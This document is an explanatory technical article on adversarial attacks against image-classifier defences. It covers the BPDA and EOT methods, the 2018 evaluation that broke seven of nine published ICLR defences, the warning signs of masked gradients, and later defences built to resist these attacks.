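The approximation g(x) ≈ x does not imply that g has a slope of about 1, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Rounding to the nearest tenth changes a pixel's value by at most 0.05, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. However, as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, its rounded value also goes from 0 to 1, so the average slope over that range is 1. The identity therefore has the right average slope for changes that are large compared with the rounding interval. Athalye and colleagues claimed only that the approximation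 is useful enough to produce an adversarial example over many iterations.

In a simple example, a defence g rounds a single input value x to the nearest quarter, and the classifier picks the true class when 0.7 − g(x) is positive. The attack starts at x = 0.60, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01.

At x = 0.60 the rounded value is 0.50, so the true class wins by a margin of 0.20. The true gradient is zero, so PGD does not move. If the backward pass replaces rounding with the identity, the slope of the margin is −1, and the attacker should raise x to reduce the margin.

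| Step | x | g(x) | Real margin, 0.7 − g(x) | Margin with the stand-in on both passes, 0.7 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two steps don't change the rounded value, so the loss stays the same. At the third, x passes 0.625, the rounded value jumps to 0.75 and the prediction flips. An optimiser that accepts only steps that increase the loss would have stopped at the start.

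### Why only the backward pass changes

The last column of the table gives the margin an attacker would calculate after replacing the rounding on both passes. This margin is still positive at 0.65, the edge of the budget, so the attacker would report that no adversarial example exists even though they had already found one.

The opposite error is also possible. If the classifier picks the true class when 0.55 − g(x) is positive, the real classifier is still correct at x = 0.60, with a margin of 0.05. The smoothed version gives −0.05 there, so an attack that stops at the first misclassification would stop immediately, with an image that does not fool the real model. Checking every step against the real defence, as He and colleagues did, catches both errors about whether an image fools the model, but the smoothed model still determines the direction of the search.

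The forward pass needs accurate values because it determines the loss, the predicted label and the points at which backpropagation evaluates the later layers' derivatives, while the backward pass needs only a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes failed completely against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model. Against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a string of zeros and ones, it was many times less effective than BPDA. Shin and Song's results show that using a stand-in on both passes can work when it is very close to the original function. Their cubic approximation of rounding stays within an eighth of a rounding interval of the true rounded value.

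### The general algorithm

The layer without a useful derivative, fᵢ, may also sit inside the network, and its output need not resemble its input. BPDA then needs a differentiable function s that approximates fᵢ. For each image, the attack goes as follows.

1. Run the current image through the whole real network, including fᵢ, and store the values each layer receives.
2. Compute the loss from the real output.
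3. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of fᵢ in the usual way, using the stored values.
4. At fᵢ, multiply by the derivatives of s instead, evaluated at the values that fᵢ actually received.
5. Continue backpropagating through the earlier layers to the pixels.
6. Take a PGD step, return the image to the permitted budget, and check whether the real network misclassifies it. If it does not, go back to step 1.

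In the chain-rule formula for the gradient, this changes a single factor:

J₁ᵀ … Ŝᵢᵀ … Jₙᵀ ∇L(F)

where Ŝᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of s, replaces Jᵢ.

Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with correct gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. Their attacks used between 100 and 10,000 iterations. They add that the method also works on differentiable networks, where a stand-in may give a more useful gradient than the real one.

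Modern software makes the substitution short to write. Deep-learning libraries have a "stop-gradient" operator, which passes a value forwards but has a derivative of zero. The attacker replaces the layer with

s(x) + stop( g(x) − s(x) )

In the rounding example at x = 0.60, this is 0.60 + stop(0.50 − 0.60). The value is 0.50, which matches the real defence's output, and the slope is 1, from the first term. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes an attack library with a ready-made BPDA wrapper. The user supplies the defence and either a stand-in function or the derivative itself, and any gradient attack in the library can then run on the result.

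Tramèr and colleagues suggest that BPDA can be seen as a transfer attack from a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. This description fits the 2017 attacks on smoothed copies well, but it fits BPDA less well because its forward and backward passes do not belong to the same model. Yin and colleagues point out that a straight-through gradient in training is not the gradient of the loss, and in general is not the gradient of any function, so there may be no easier model whose loss BPDA is climbing.

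### Building a stand-in

When a defence only cleans an image, the identity function is the natural first choice of approximation. For a defence with several steps, the attacker can keep the exact derivative of every differentiable step and approximate only the others, as Shin and Song did with JPEG. If no suitable formula is available, the attacker can train a network to imitate the defence.

Thermometer encoding needs a stand-in of its own, because its output has a different form from its input. With l levels, it turns a pixel value x into a list of l entries:

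τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel passes k/l and has a slope of zero everywhere else. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp, clipped so that it stays between 0 and 1:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66, the first six entries of τ̂ are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the other four are zero. Rounding these values up gives the real encoding, 1111110000. The paper states that rounding them down does so, but that gives ten zeros. The error does not affect the attack, which uses only the slope of the ramp.

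That slope is 1 for each entry whose threshold lies below the pixel value and 0 for the rest. The gradient for a pixel at 0.66 is therefore the sum of the classifier's gradients for entries 1 to 6. This sum is only a rough guide because it omits entry 7, which would switch on if the pixel rose to 0.71, and fully counts entries 1 to 5, which no small change would affect. The attack that used it was still far stronger than the one the defence's designers had used.

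The ramp is a poor replacement on the forward pass, probably because the classifier has been trained on entries that are exactly 0 or 1. In the same example, the ramp would give it 0.06 instead of 1.

### Combining BPDA with EOT

Some defences are both random and non-differentiable. One that Athalye and colleagues attacked deletes random pixels and fills them in by solving an optimisation problem. Another, image quilting, replaces small patches of the image with patches from clean images. For these they used BPDA within each random draw and EOT across the draws:

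1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Make n independent sets of the defence's random choices, r₁ to rₙ.
3. For each set, run the real defence on the current image and the classifier on the result. This takes n forward passes.
4. Backpropagate each of the n losses through the classifier and then through the stand-in. This takes n backward passes.
5. Average the n gradients.
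6. Take a PGD step and return the image to the budget.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with new random choices until N steps are complete, then test the image on fresh draws.

With the identity as stand-in, the averaged gradient is

(1/n) Σⱼ ∇f evaluated at g(x; rⱼ)

where g(x; rⱼ) is the output of the defence for the random choices rⱼ.

The attack takes N × n forward passes and as many backward passes for each image. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off neurons. With ten draws and 1,000 steps, each image needs 10,000 passes in each direction, so an evaluation on 1,000 images needs 10 million of each. The real defence also runs 10,000 times per image, which may take the most computation if it solves an optimisation problem every time. Using the identity as the approximation adds no computation to the backward pass.

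Averaging the gradient over more random draws reduces the random error but not the error from the differentiable approximation. If the approximation is poor, the average converges to the wrong direction as the number of draws grows.

The combination does work on the earlier example of a random offset followed by rounding to the nearest tenth, where EOT alone failed. The identity gives every draw a slope of 1, which is also the slope of the average output, so the combined gradient is exact for a linear classifier.

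### When a straight-through gradient points uphill

When the classifier is not linear, the straight-through gradient for the same defence can be wrong. Suppose the loss is z², where z is the rounded pixel, and the pixel is at 0.32. The rounded value is 0.3 with probability 0.8 and 0.4 with probability 0.2. Moving the pixel changes only these probabilities, so the true slope of the average loss is the difference between the two losses divided by the rounding step, (0.16 − 0.09)/0.1 = 0.7. The straight-through gradient averages the slopes of the loss at the two points, 0.6 and 0.8, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 0.64. This estimate is slightly low but has the right sign. If the loss curved sharply between 0.3 and 0.4, the slopes at those points could be very different from the true slope, and the estimate could have the wrong sign.

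*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the straight-through estimator for networks of random binary neurons by replacing both the loss and the probability distribution of the noise with linear approximations. The derivation assumes a differentiable loss and neurons whose inputs depend on the previous layer in a particular algebraic form. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), researchers use the name "straight-through" both for this estimator and for the cruder practice of setting the derivative to 1. The 2025 paper connects the two by showing that many smooth stand-ins in effect approximate the gradient of a network with added noise.

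A defence with no randomness has no such average, and its true gradient is zero, but an attack can still make progress if a step of finite size raises the loss. For rounding, suppose the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that increases the loss according to the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. Rounding treats every pixel separately and never reverses the order of two values, so each rounded pixel either stays where it is or moves in that direction. The loss therefore cannot fall, as long as the jumps are small enough for the gradient to remain accurate. Jumps of a quarter of the brightness range may be too large, and the argument does not cover JPEG, in which one pixel affects a whole block.

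Yin and colleagues proved a stronger result about training. They studied a network with one layer of binary neurons between two sets of trainable weights, with random Gaussian inputs and a squared-error loss. For any single input, the loss is flat almost everywhere as a function of the first set of weights. Averaged over all inputs, the loss varies smoothly, so it has a true gradient to compare with the straight-through one. They tested three stand-ins: the identity, the ReLU function (zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise), and a ReLU clipped at 1.

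With the ReLU or clipped ReLU, following the average straight-through gradient reduces the average loss. If the steps are small enough and the first set of weights stays away from zero, training converges to a minimum or a saddle point, where the true gradient is zero. The identity lacks this guarantee because its estimated gradient does not shrink to zero near some local minima, so training can move away from them. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training with the identity or plain ReLU left a good minimum for one with much higher loss. This instability matters less to an attacker, who can stop at the first image the real model misclassifies.

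A more accurate stand-in is not always better. *Estimator Meets Equilibrium Perspective* (2023), a paper on training binary networks, reports that stand-ins closer to the true step function reduce the estimation error but make the gradients less stable. A stand-in that copied the rounding perfectly, including its slope, would again give the attacker a gradient of zero.

Yin and colleagues mention BPDA as a similar method, but their theorem does not extend to it. They average over random inputs and adjust the weights, while an attacker has one image, fixed weights and usually a much deeper network. PGD also uses only the sign of each gradient component and must keep the perturbation within a set limit. Even for training, the case for the estimator is still largely empirical. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses it to fit models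 of random reactions, describes the gradients as biased and shows by experiment that they work. When a BPDA attack fails, an evaluator therefore has no theorem to establish whether the defence is robust or the stand-in is poor.

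## The 2018 test of nine published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested their three attack techniques on defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Of the 13 defence papers they counted in the programme, they tested the nine that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it mathematically. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other one partly, while the claims of the remaining two defences held up. The work won a best paper award at ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

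The designers took evaluation seriously, and most devoted about half of their paper to it. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence on the dataset and with the kind of perturbation its designers had chosen, so the rows below can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in earlier attacks (%) | New attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50 | BPDA | 0 |
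| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80 | BPDA | 30 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, normalised L2 0.01 | Over 60 for the strongest | BPDA and EOT | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Detector only | High-confidence examples | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Single-step tests only | EOT | 0 (on a flawed copy) |
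| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8 | EOT | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46 | BPDA | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005 per pixel | Over 95 for the strongest version | BPDA | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Claim upheld | Ordinary gradient attacks | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16 | Ordinary gradient attacks | 15 |

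"Completely" is slightly imprecise for these results. PixelDefend kept 9 per cent accuracy, which is about what random guessing would score on ten classes. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30 per cent, but adversarial training alone keeps more.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. It was meant to break the almost linear response of neural networks to their inputs, which, according to an older argument, is why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model, many tiny changes add up. If a linear classifier has 3,000 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, moving each input by 0.03 in the right direction shifts the output by 9.

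Gradient descent cannot run directly on such strings, so the designers built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It left an encoded CIFAR-10 network with 50 per cent accuracy. When they also trained the network on examples from seven steps of LS-PGA, its accuracy rose to 80 per cent. For MNIST, *Thermometer Encoding* reports a smaller gain, from 93.20 to 94.30 per cent under the "strongest known white-box attack".

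BPDA, with a ramp as the stand-in, reduced the first network to 1 per cent accuracy at about half the designers' budget and to zero at the full budget. Athalye and colleagues saw no measurable improvement over a network with no defence. For the adversarially trained version, they reproduced the 80 per cent accuracy under LS-PGA, then lowered it to 30 per cent with BPDA (an earlier draft gave 20 per cent). Adversarial training alone keeps 47 per cent at this budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. They think the network could not adapt to a stronger attack because it had trained only on examples from a comparatively weak one.

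### Five input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues changed each image before classifying it. Their baselines were cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression. They also proposed two stronger transformations. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from clean patches, and total variance minimisation refills randomly deleted pixels in a way that favours smooth images. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), total variance minimisation is slow because it solves a new optimisation problem for every input, and quilting lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

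Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60 per cent of strong grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has only part of the relevant information, and 90 per cent of strong black-box attacks. They attributed this to the defences' "non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness", the two properties that BPDA and EOT address. They made no white-box claim in their abstract, but they had also tried white-box attacks without success. They thought it particularly important that the attacker could not see the random draws.

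Athalye and colleagues used EOT alone against cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in against JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels. Total variance minimisation and quilting needed both. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to zero at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, and the attack reached its target label every time. In a private reply, which Athalye and colleagues printed as a footnote, Guo's group said that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process. That may well be true, but it assumes a weaker attacker than the white-box one.

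The published paper gives inconsistent sizes for this perturbation. The summary table lists 0.005, while the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and a normalised L2 distance of 0.01. The normalised distance is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image's root-mean-square value is at most 1, so a normalised distance of 0.01 allows a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01. The 0.05 is therefore almost certainly a typo for 0.005, which gives a normalised distance of 0.01 for an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5.

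### A detector based on nearest neighbours

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the distances from an input to its neighbours are spread out. For the k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples, at distances r₁ to rₖ, the estimate is

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ) )⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. Four at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 26, because similar distances are typical of high-dimensional spaces. The designers measured distances between activations at every layer of the network, found that LID was much larger for adversarial examples from existing attacks, and trained a simple classifier to detect them.

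They stressed that they did not intend LID as a defence, but argued that it was hard to evade. As evidence, they added a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss, and the modified attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the choice of neighbours. The gradient moves the input relative to its current neighbours, but a successful example may need different ones. The gradient therefore points in an unhelpful direction even though the formula is differentiable.

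The attack on LID targeted the classifier as if the detector were absent, without repairing the gradient, and continued until the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence. The detector passed 97 per cent of these images as clean, compared with 98 per cent of unaltered test images. An attacker who knew nothing about LID would have beaten it, so this result depends less on the quality of a differentiable approximation than the BPDA results do.

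### Stochastic activation pruning and its erratum

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off neurons in each layer, more often those with small outputs, and scales up the rest to compensate. (Athalye and colleagues describe the opposite bias in their summary.) Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step and so rely on one random draw.

Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, because the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9 per cent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

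Athalye and colleagues obtained these numbers from their own implementation of SAP, because complete source code was available for only four of the nine defences and SAP was not one of them. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), by one of SAP's designers and Carlini, reports a flaw in that implementation which made the defence weaker than it should have been. The 2018 attack fails on a correct implementation, but a new attack that uses BPDA reduces accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

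SAP is still broken, but for two years the published evidence did not show it. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues said they had reproduced each defence's original results against the weaker attacks and shown their own results to the designers. Those checks did not catch their error on SAP before publication. They also said in the talk that they might still be wrong and that their code was public.

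### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that resizes each 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. Size and position can combine in 12,528 ways. The defence needs no retraining and lowers Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images by only 2.7 percentage points.

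Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attack would account for every combination. They called this "computationally impossible", because defeating so many patterns at once would take extremely long and "may not even converge". They instead attacked 21 fixed patterns, made from five image sizes and up to five positions for each.

On Inception-v3, the Carlini-Wagner attack optimised for these 21 patterns left 0.6 per cent accuracy on the patterns themselves and 62.9 per cent on random ones. Xie and colleagues took the second figure as evidence of robustness. The gap between the two figures suggests instead that the attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns, which is how Athalye and colleagues interpreted it. EOT's inventors had seen the same thing when an image optimised for five fixed zoom levels failed at the levels in between. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how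 narrow the overfitting can be. When they optimised images for three of the four possible positions in a frame one pixel larger than the image, the network still classified 70.2 per cent of them correctly in the fourth.

An attacker using EOT can estimate the average gradient over all 12,528 patterns from a few fresh random draws at each step. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce accuracy to zero and obtain the target label on every image. Their attack could change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels, which is less than the 10 levels allowed in the test that produced the earlier figure of 32.8 per cent.

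For this result they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in ten runs out of ten, because a randomised model may label the same image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. An image that fools the model in 80 per cent of runs passes this test only about 11 per cent of the time. It has to fool the model in about 93 per cent of runs to pass half the time. The rule favours the defence, especially since a real attacker who can submit an image repeatedly may need only one error. Under the same rule, their version of SAP kept just under 10 per cent accuracy instead of zero.

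The zero accuracy reported for random resizing is for Inception-v3 with only the random layers added. Xie and colleagues' best version added the layers to an adversarially trained network. It kept 86.1 per cent accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack on 21 patterns, and a variant came second of 107 defences in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. Athalye and colleagues report no result for this combination, and acknowledged in the talk that they had usually not tested defences with adversarial training added. The competition does not show whether the combination would withstand an attack designed for it, because the organisers ran the same 156 attacks against every entry.

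### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two defences used generative models to remove the perturbation before classification. PixelDefend's designers argued that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions of the training distribution. Their defence uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, to search for the most probable image near the input. The search is greedy, choosing one pixel at a time without revising earlier choices.

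PixelDefend kept 46 per cent accuracy with an ordinary classifier in its designers' tests. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because backpropagating through every step of the search would take a lot of computation and the gradient would vanish. BPDA avoids both problems by treating PixelDefend as the identity function on the backward pass, and it cut accuracy to 9 per cent. Athalye and colleagues ran this attack with PixelCNN++, a later version of the model for which trained weights were available. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

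Defense-GAN replaces the input x with the nearest image that a generator G can produce. G is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN) and turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The defence searches for the best z by gradient descent from several random starting points, then classifies G(z). Its designers attacked it by backpropagating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled their most vulnerable version on 30 per cent of images and their strongest on under 5 per cent.

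Athalye and colleagues first tested whether the principle was sound. They searched over z for generator images that were close to the original but had a different label, and succeeded every time. On average, these images were only 1.46 times as far from the original as an attack on an undefended classifier required. They often failed against the real defence because its approximate search alters them.

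Their second attack therefore used BPDA on the defence as it runs in practice, and reduced its accuracy to 55 per cent (the published success rate is 45 per cent). Defense-GAN resisted attack partly because its own search was inaccurate. In 2019, other researchers reduced its accuracy to 3 per cent by searching for pairs of nearby generator images that received different labels.

### Adversarial training as the baseline

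Adversarial training has no step that blocks gradients. The defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the weights θ minimise the loss that the attacker is trying to maximise:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; F_θ) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

The expectation is over training images x and their labels y. PGD approximately solves the inner problem for each batch of images, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights.

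Athalye and colleagues could attack the resulting network with ordinary gradients. Their attack succeeded on some images, as the designers had said an attack would, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47 per cent at a budget of 0.031. This is far from full robustness, but no other defence in the test did better at this budget. Athalye and colleagues did not invalidate any of the designers' claims, and they noted that the designers had already run all the checks they recommended for obfuscated gradients. They also noted that earlier work had found the defence difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited protection against other kinds.

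Cascade adversarial training reduces the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. The defender trains one network, attacks it with an iterative method, and adds the resulting examples to the training set of a second network. The second network otherwise trains on single-step examples, which take less computation, with an extra loss term that keeps its logits for clean and adversarial images close together. At a budget of 0.015 it kept 15 per cent accuracy according to the results table and 16 per cent according to the text, while standard adversarial training kept over 70 per cent. Cascade training was not a good defence, but the published claim about it held up because its designers had already used a strong attack and reported the low accuracy.

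### Five signs of a masked gradient

Most of the seven broken defences could have raised suspicion before anyone designed a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it is probably stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, as happened with defensive distillation.
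3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it contains every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. With adversarial training, it kept 80 per cent accuracy under LS-PGA, the white-box attack, but only 67 per cent against adversarial examples transferred from a standard adversarially trained network. LS-PGA had therefore missed an adversarial example for at least 13 images in every 100.

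The unlimited attacks on Defense-GAN and LID showed the third sign, since both should have succeeded on every image but did not. Random resizing appears to show the first. In Xie and colleagues' 21-pattern test on Inception-v3, accuracy was 32.8 per cent under the single-step attack and 62.9 per cent under the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the single-step attack used its full allowance of 10 brightness levels, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looked for the smallest change that worked, and such a change is easily undone.

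Their tables also show the fifth sign in the adversarially trained network, before they added any random layers. As the single-step attack grew from 2 to 5 to 10 brightness levels, accuracy rose from 84.4 to 87.4 to 90.2 per cent. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut the same network's accuracy to 0.9 per cent. On Inception-v3 with no defence, accuracy under the single-step attack also stayed near a third at every size. So the sign can come from a crude attack as well as from a defence that hides its gradient, and in either case the accuracy figure is weak evidence of robustness.

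### Why a break is easier to show than security

One working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but proving the claim would require showing that no attack within the threat model succeeds, including attacks not yet invented. Athalye and colleagues concluded in their talk that an evaluation should try to prove the defence wrong, and that the best available result is a serious attempt that fails. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial images is not such an attempt, because a real attacker will have read the paper and will target that particular defence.

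Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as a success for the defence only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60 of 100 images, with 30 images in common. Either attack alone gives 40 per cent accuracy, but together they fool the model on 90 images, so the accuracy to report is 10 per cent.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject limits on the attacker's computation, on which Xie and colleagues based their argument about 12,528 patterns. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Cryptography does rely on computational limits, but breaking it would take more computation than any attacker could perform. Averaging ten gradients, as in the attack on SAP, only multiplies the computation for each step by ten.

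A defender whose system had several parts could object that the attacks had beaten each part separately but never the whole system. Athalye and colleagues accepted this, but replied that combining weak defences does not usually produce a strong one, unless there is an argument that each part covers another's weakness. They cited earlier attacks on such combinations by He and colleagues.

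## Defences for which the identity is a poor stand-in, 2019 to 2026

The identity is a natural stand-in for a defence that returns nearly the same image. After 2018, some designers accepted that their defences had to withstand BPDA, so they looked for steps that change the image so much, or in such a complicated way, that an attacker would have no good stand-in for them.

### An adversarial search inside the defence

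Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, proposed a defence that runs a gradient attack on a small second network before classifying an image, then passes the resulting adversarial image to the main classifier. The attack starts from a random point near the image and takes 13 signed gradient steps towards the second network's least likely label. It can change each pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the 0.031 that Xiao and Zheng allow the real attacker. They train the main classifier on images altered in the same way, so it learns to recognise them despite the heavy noise.

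They justify this design by arguing that every known way of getting a gradient through the search fails. Ordinary differentiation fails because each step contains a sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. BPDA can replace the sign with a smooth function, and this found adversarial examples when the search had only one or two steps, but hardly any when it had more than four, because the errors in the derivative multiply across steps. If the stand-in's derivative is 20 per cent too large at every step, the product is 44 per cent too large after two steps and almost eleven times its true value after thirteen. When the errors differ between pixels, they change the direction of the gradient as well as its size.

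Estimating the slope from two nearby inputs doesn't work either. The searches that start from them may end at the same local minimum, which gives a slope of zero, or at two different ones, which gives an enormous slope. Reparameterisation would need a function that produces the second network's adversarial examples directly, without PGD, and no such function is known. Xiao and Zheng trained a network to imitate the search, but it overfitted, and attacks that used it lowered the defence's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

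That leaves the identity. Xiao and Zheng argued that it fails only if the transformed image is far from the original even after averaging over the random starting points, and they tested this by changing the second network. When that network was untrained, the average transformed image was only 0.005 from the original in L∞ distance, and BPDA with the identity left 30.6 per cent accuracy. After 20 epochs of ordinary training the distance was 0.136 and the accuracy 62.9 per cent. With an adversarially trained network they were 0.272 and 80.5 per cent. (The last distance exceeds the 0.2 that the search allows, so these distances may be on a different scale.)

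On CIFAR-10, the defence had 82.9 per cent accuracy on clean images, 80.2 per cent under every form of BPDA tested, and 78.1 per cent under the strongest attack tested. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture kept 42.7 per cent and took 460 minutes to train, compared with 82 for the defence.

These figures come from the designers' own attacks, and they show one sign of a masked gradient. A black-box attack, which transferred adversarial examples from an independently trained network, beat every white-box attack, though only by about two points. Xiao and Zheng also found that using more than 500 random draws did not strengthen the attack, and concluded that 500 were enough. That may be correct, but extra draws would also fail to help if the identity gave the wrong direction on average.

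The argument about reparameterisation is limited in a similar way. It suggests that an exact replacement for the search is very unlikely, but an attacker doesn't need an exact replacement, only a direction that tends to raise the loss.

### Preprocessing that moves the pixels

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, turned the same idea into general design criteria. They described g(x) ≈ x as the key assumption of BPDA and aimed to violate it. Their preprocessing function g should leave the classifier's predictions unchanged, produce an image very different from its input, behave randomly, and have no derivative.

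They built g from two operations. The first, a compression method based on JPEG, has no useful derivative. The second stretches and squeezes the image along a random grid, which moves pixels and drops some of them. A classifier can still recognise the picture, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison shows a large change. The normalised L2 distance between the transformed image and the original was 0.194, against 0.034 for total variance minimisation, one of the defences broken in 2018. A second version replaced the grid with the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues.

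Qiu and colleagues tested g on 100 ImageNet images with targeted attacks. BPDA combined with EOT succeeded on 7 per cent of the images against the grid version and 9 per cent against the resizing version. These rates are low partly because the attacks were targeted. With the grid version, the classifier labelled only 58 per cent of the images correctly under attack, having labelled all 100 originals correctly, and an untargeted attacker would have counted the other 42 per cent as successes.

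The perturbation limit also makes the result look odd. Qiu and colleagues took their limit of 0.05 from the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, which gives it as a root-mean-square change and almost certainly misprints 0.005. If they also applied it as a root-mean-square change, their attacker could alter a typical pixel by about 13 brightness levels out of 255. When an attack usually fails despite such a large limit, a bad gradient is a more likely cause than a robust defence.

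Their own comparisons also weaken the claim that distance from the input stops BPDA. Resizing and padding alone, at a distance of 0.227, changes the image more than the grid version does, and it withstood BPDA with the identity. But EOT, which uses the transformation's real derivative, raised the attacker's success rate to 100 per cent within 50 rounds. Moving a pixel is easy to differentiate, however far it moves, but the identity fails here because it sends the gradient back to the wrong place in the image.

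Qiu and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to overcome the compression by trial and error. They tried such an attack, running EOT on the grid distortion alone and checking after each round whether the image also fooled the full defence. The attack succeeded on 40 per cent of images after 50 rounds and on 90 per cent after 10,000, which took just under 20 hours. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent. They considered the attack too slow to be practical and showed that compressing the image two or three times slowed it further. But Athalye and colleagues had rejected limits on the attacker's computation, and by that standard the attack broke the defence.

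An attacker could also do better than trial and error by combining the exact derivative of the distortion with a smooth version of the compression, like Shin and Song's for JPEG, and averaging over random grids. BPDA allows this because its general form does not assume that g(x) ≈ x.

### BaRT and its learned stand-ins

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) relied on many transformations rather than one unusual one. Their defence, BaRT, has a pool of 25, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling, zooming and changes of colour. For each image, it applies at most ten of these in random order, each with random settings. Raff and colleagues could defeat every transformation individually, but they wanted to know whether dozens of weak defences could together make a strong one, which Athalye and colleagues had considered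 unlikely.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an account from the same project, reports that with ten transformations the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 65 per cent on clean images and 36 per cent under attack. An adversarially trained Inception v3 was 1.5 per cent accurate under attack, hence the claim that BaRT is 24 times better. Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. The team averaged each gradient over 40 random draws, more than they had seen in earlier work, and the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's multi-GPU servers.

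For each transformation with no derivative, the team trained a small neural network to imitate it. The network received the image, the coordinates of every pixel and the transformation's random settings, and learned to produce the same output as the transformation. The attack then used the network's derivative on the backward pass. NVIDIA justifies this by saying that if two functions are approximately equal, their gradients should be as well.

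Training a network to match a transformation's output does not directly train it to match the derivative, which is all that BPDA uses from the network. Two functions can have similar outputs but different derivatives, as the example of rounding and the identity showed.

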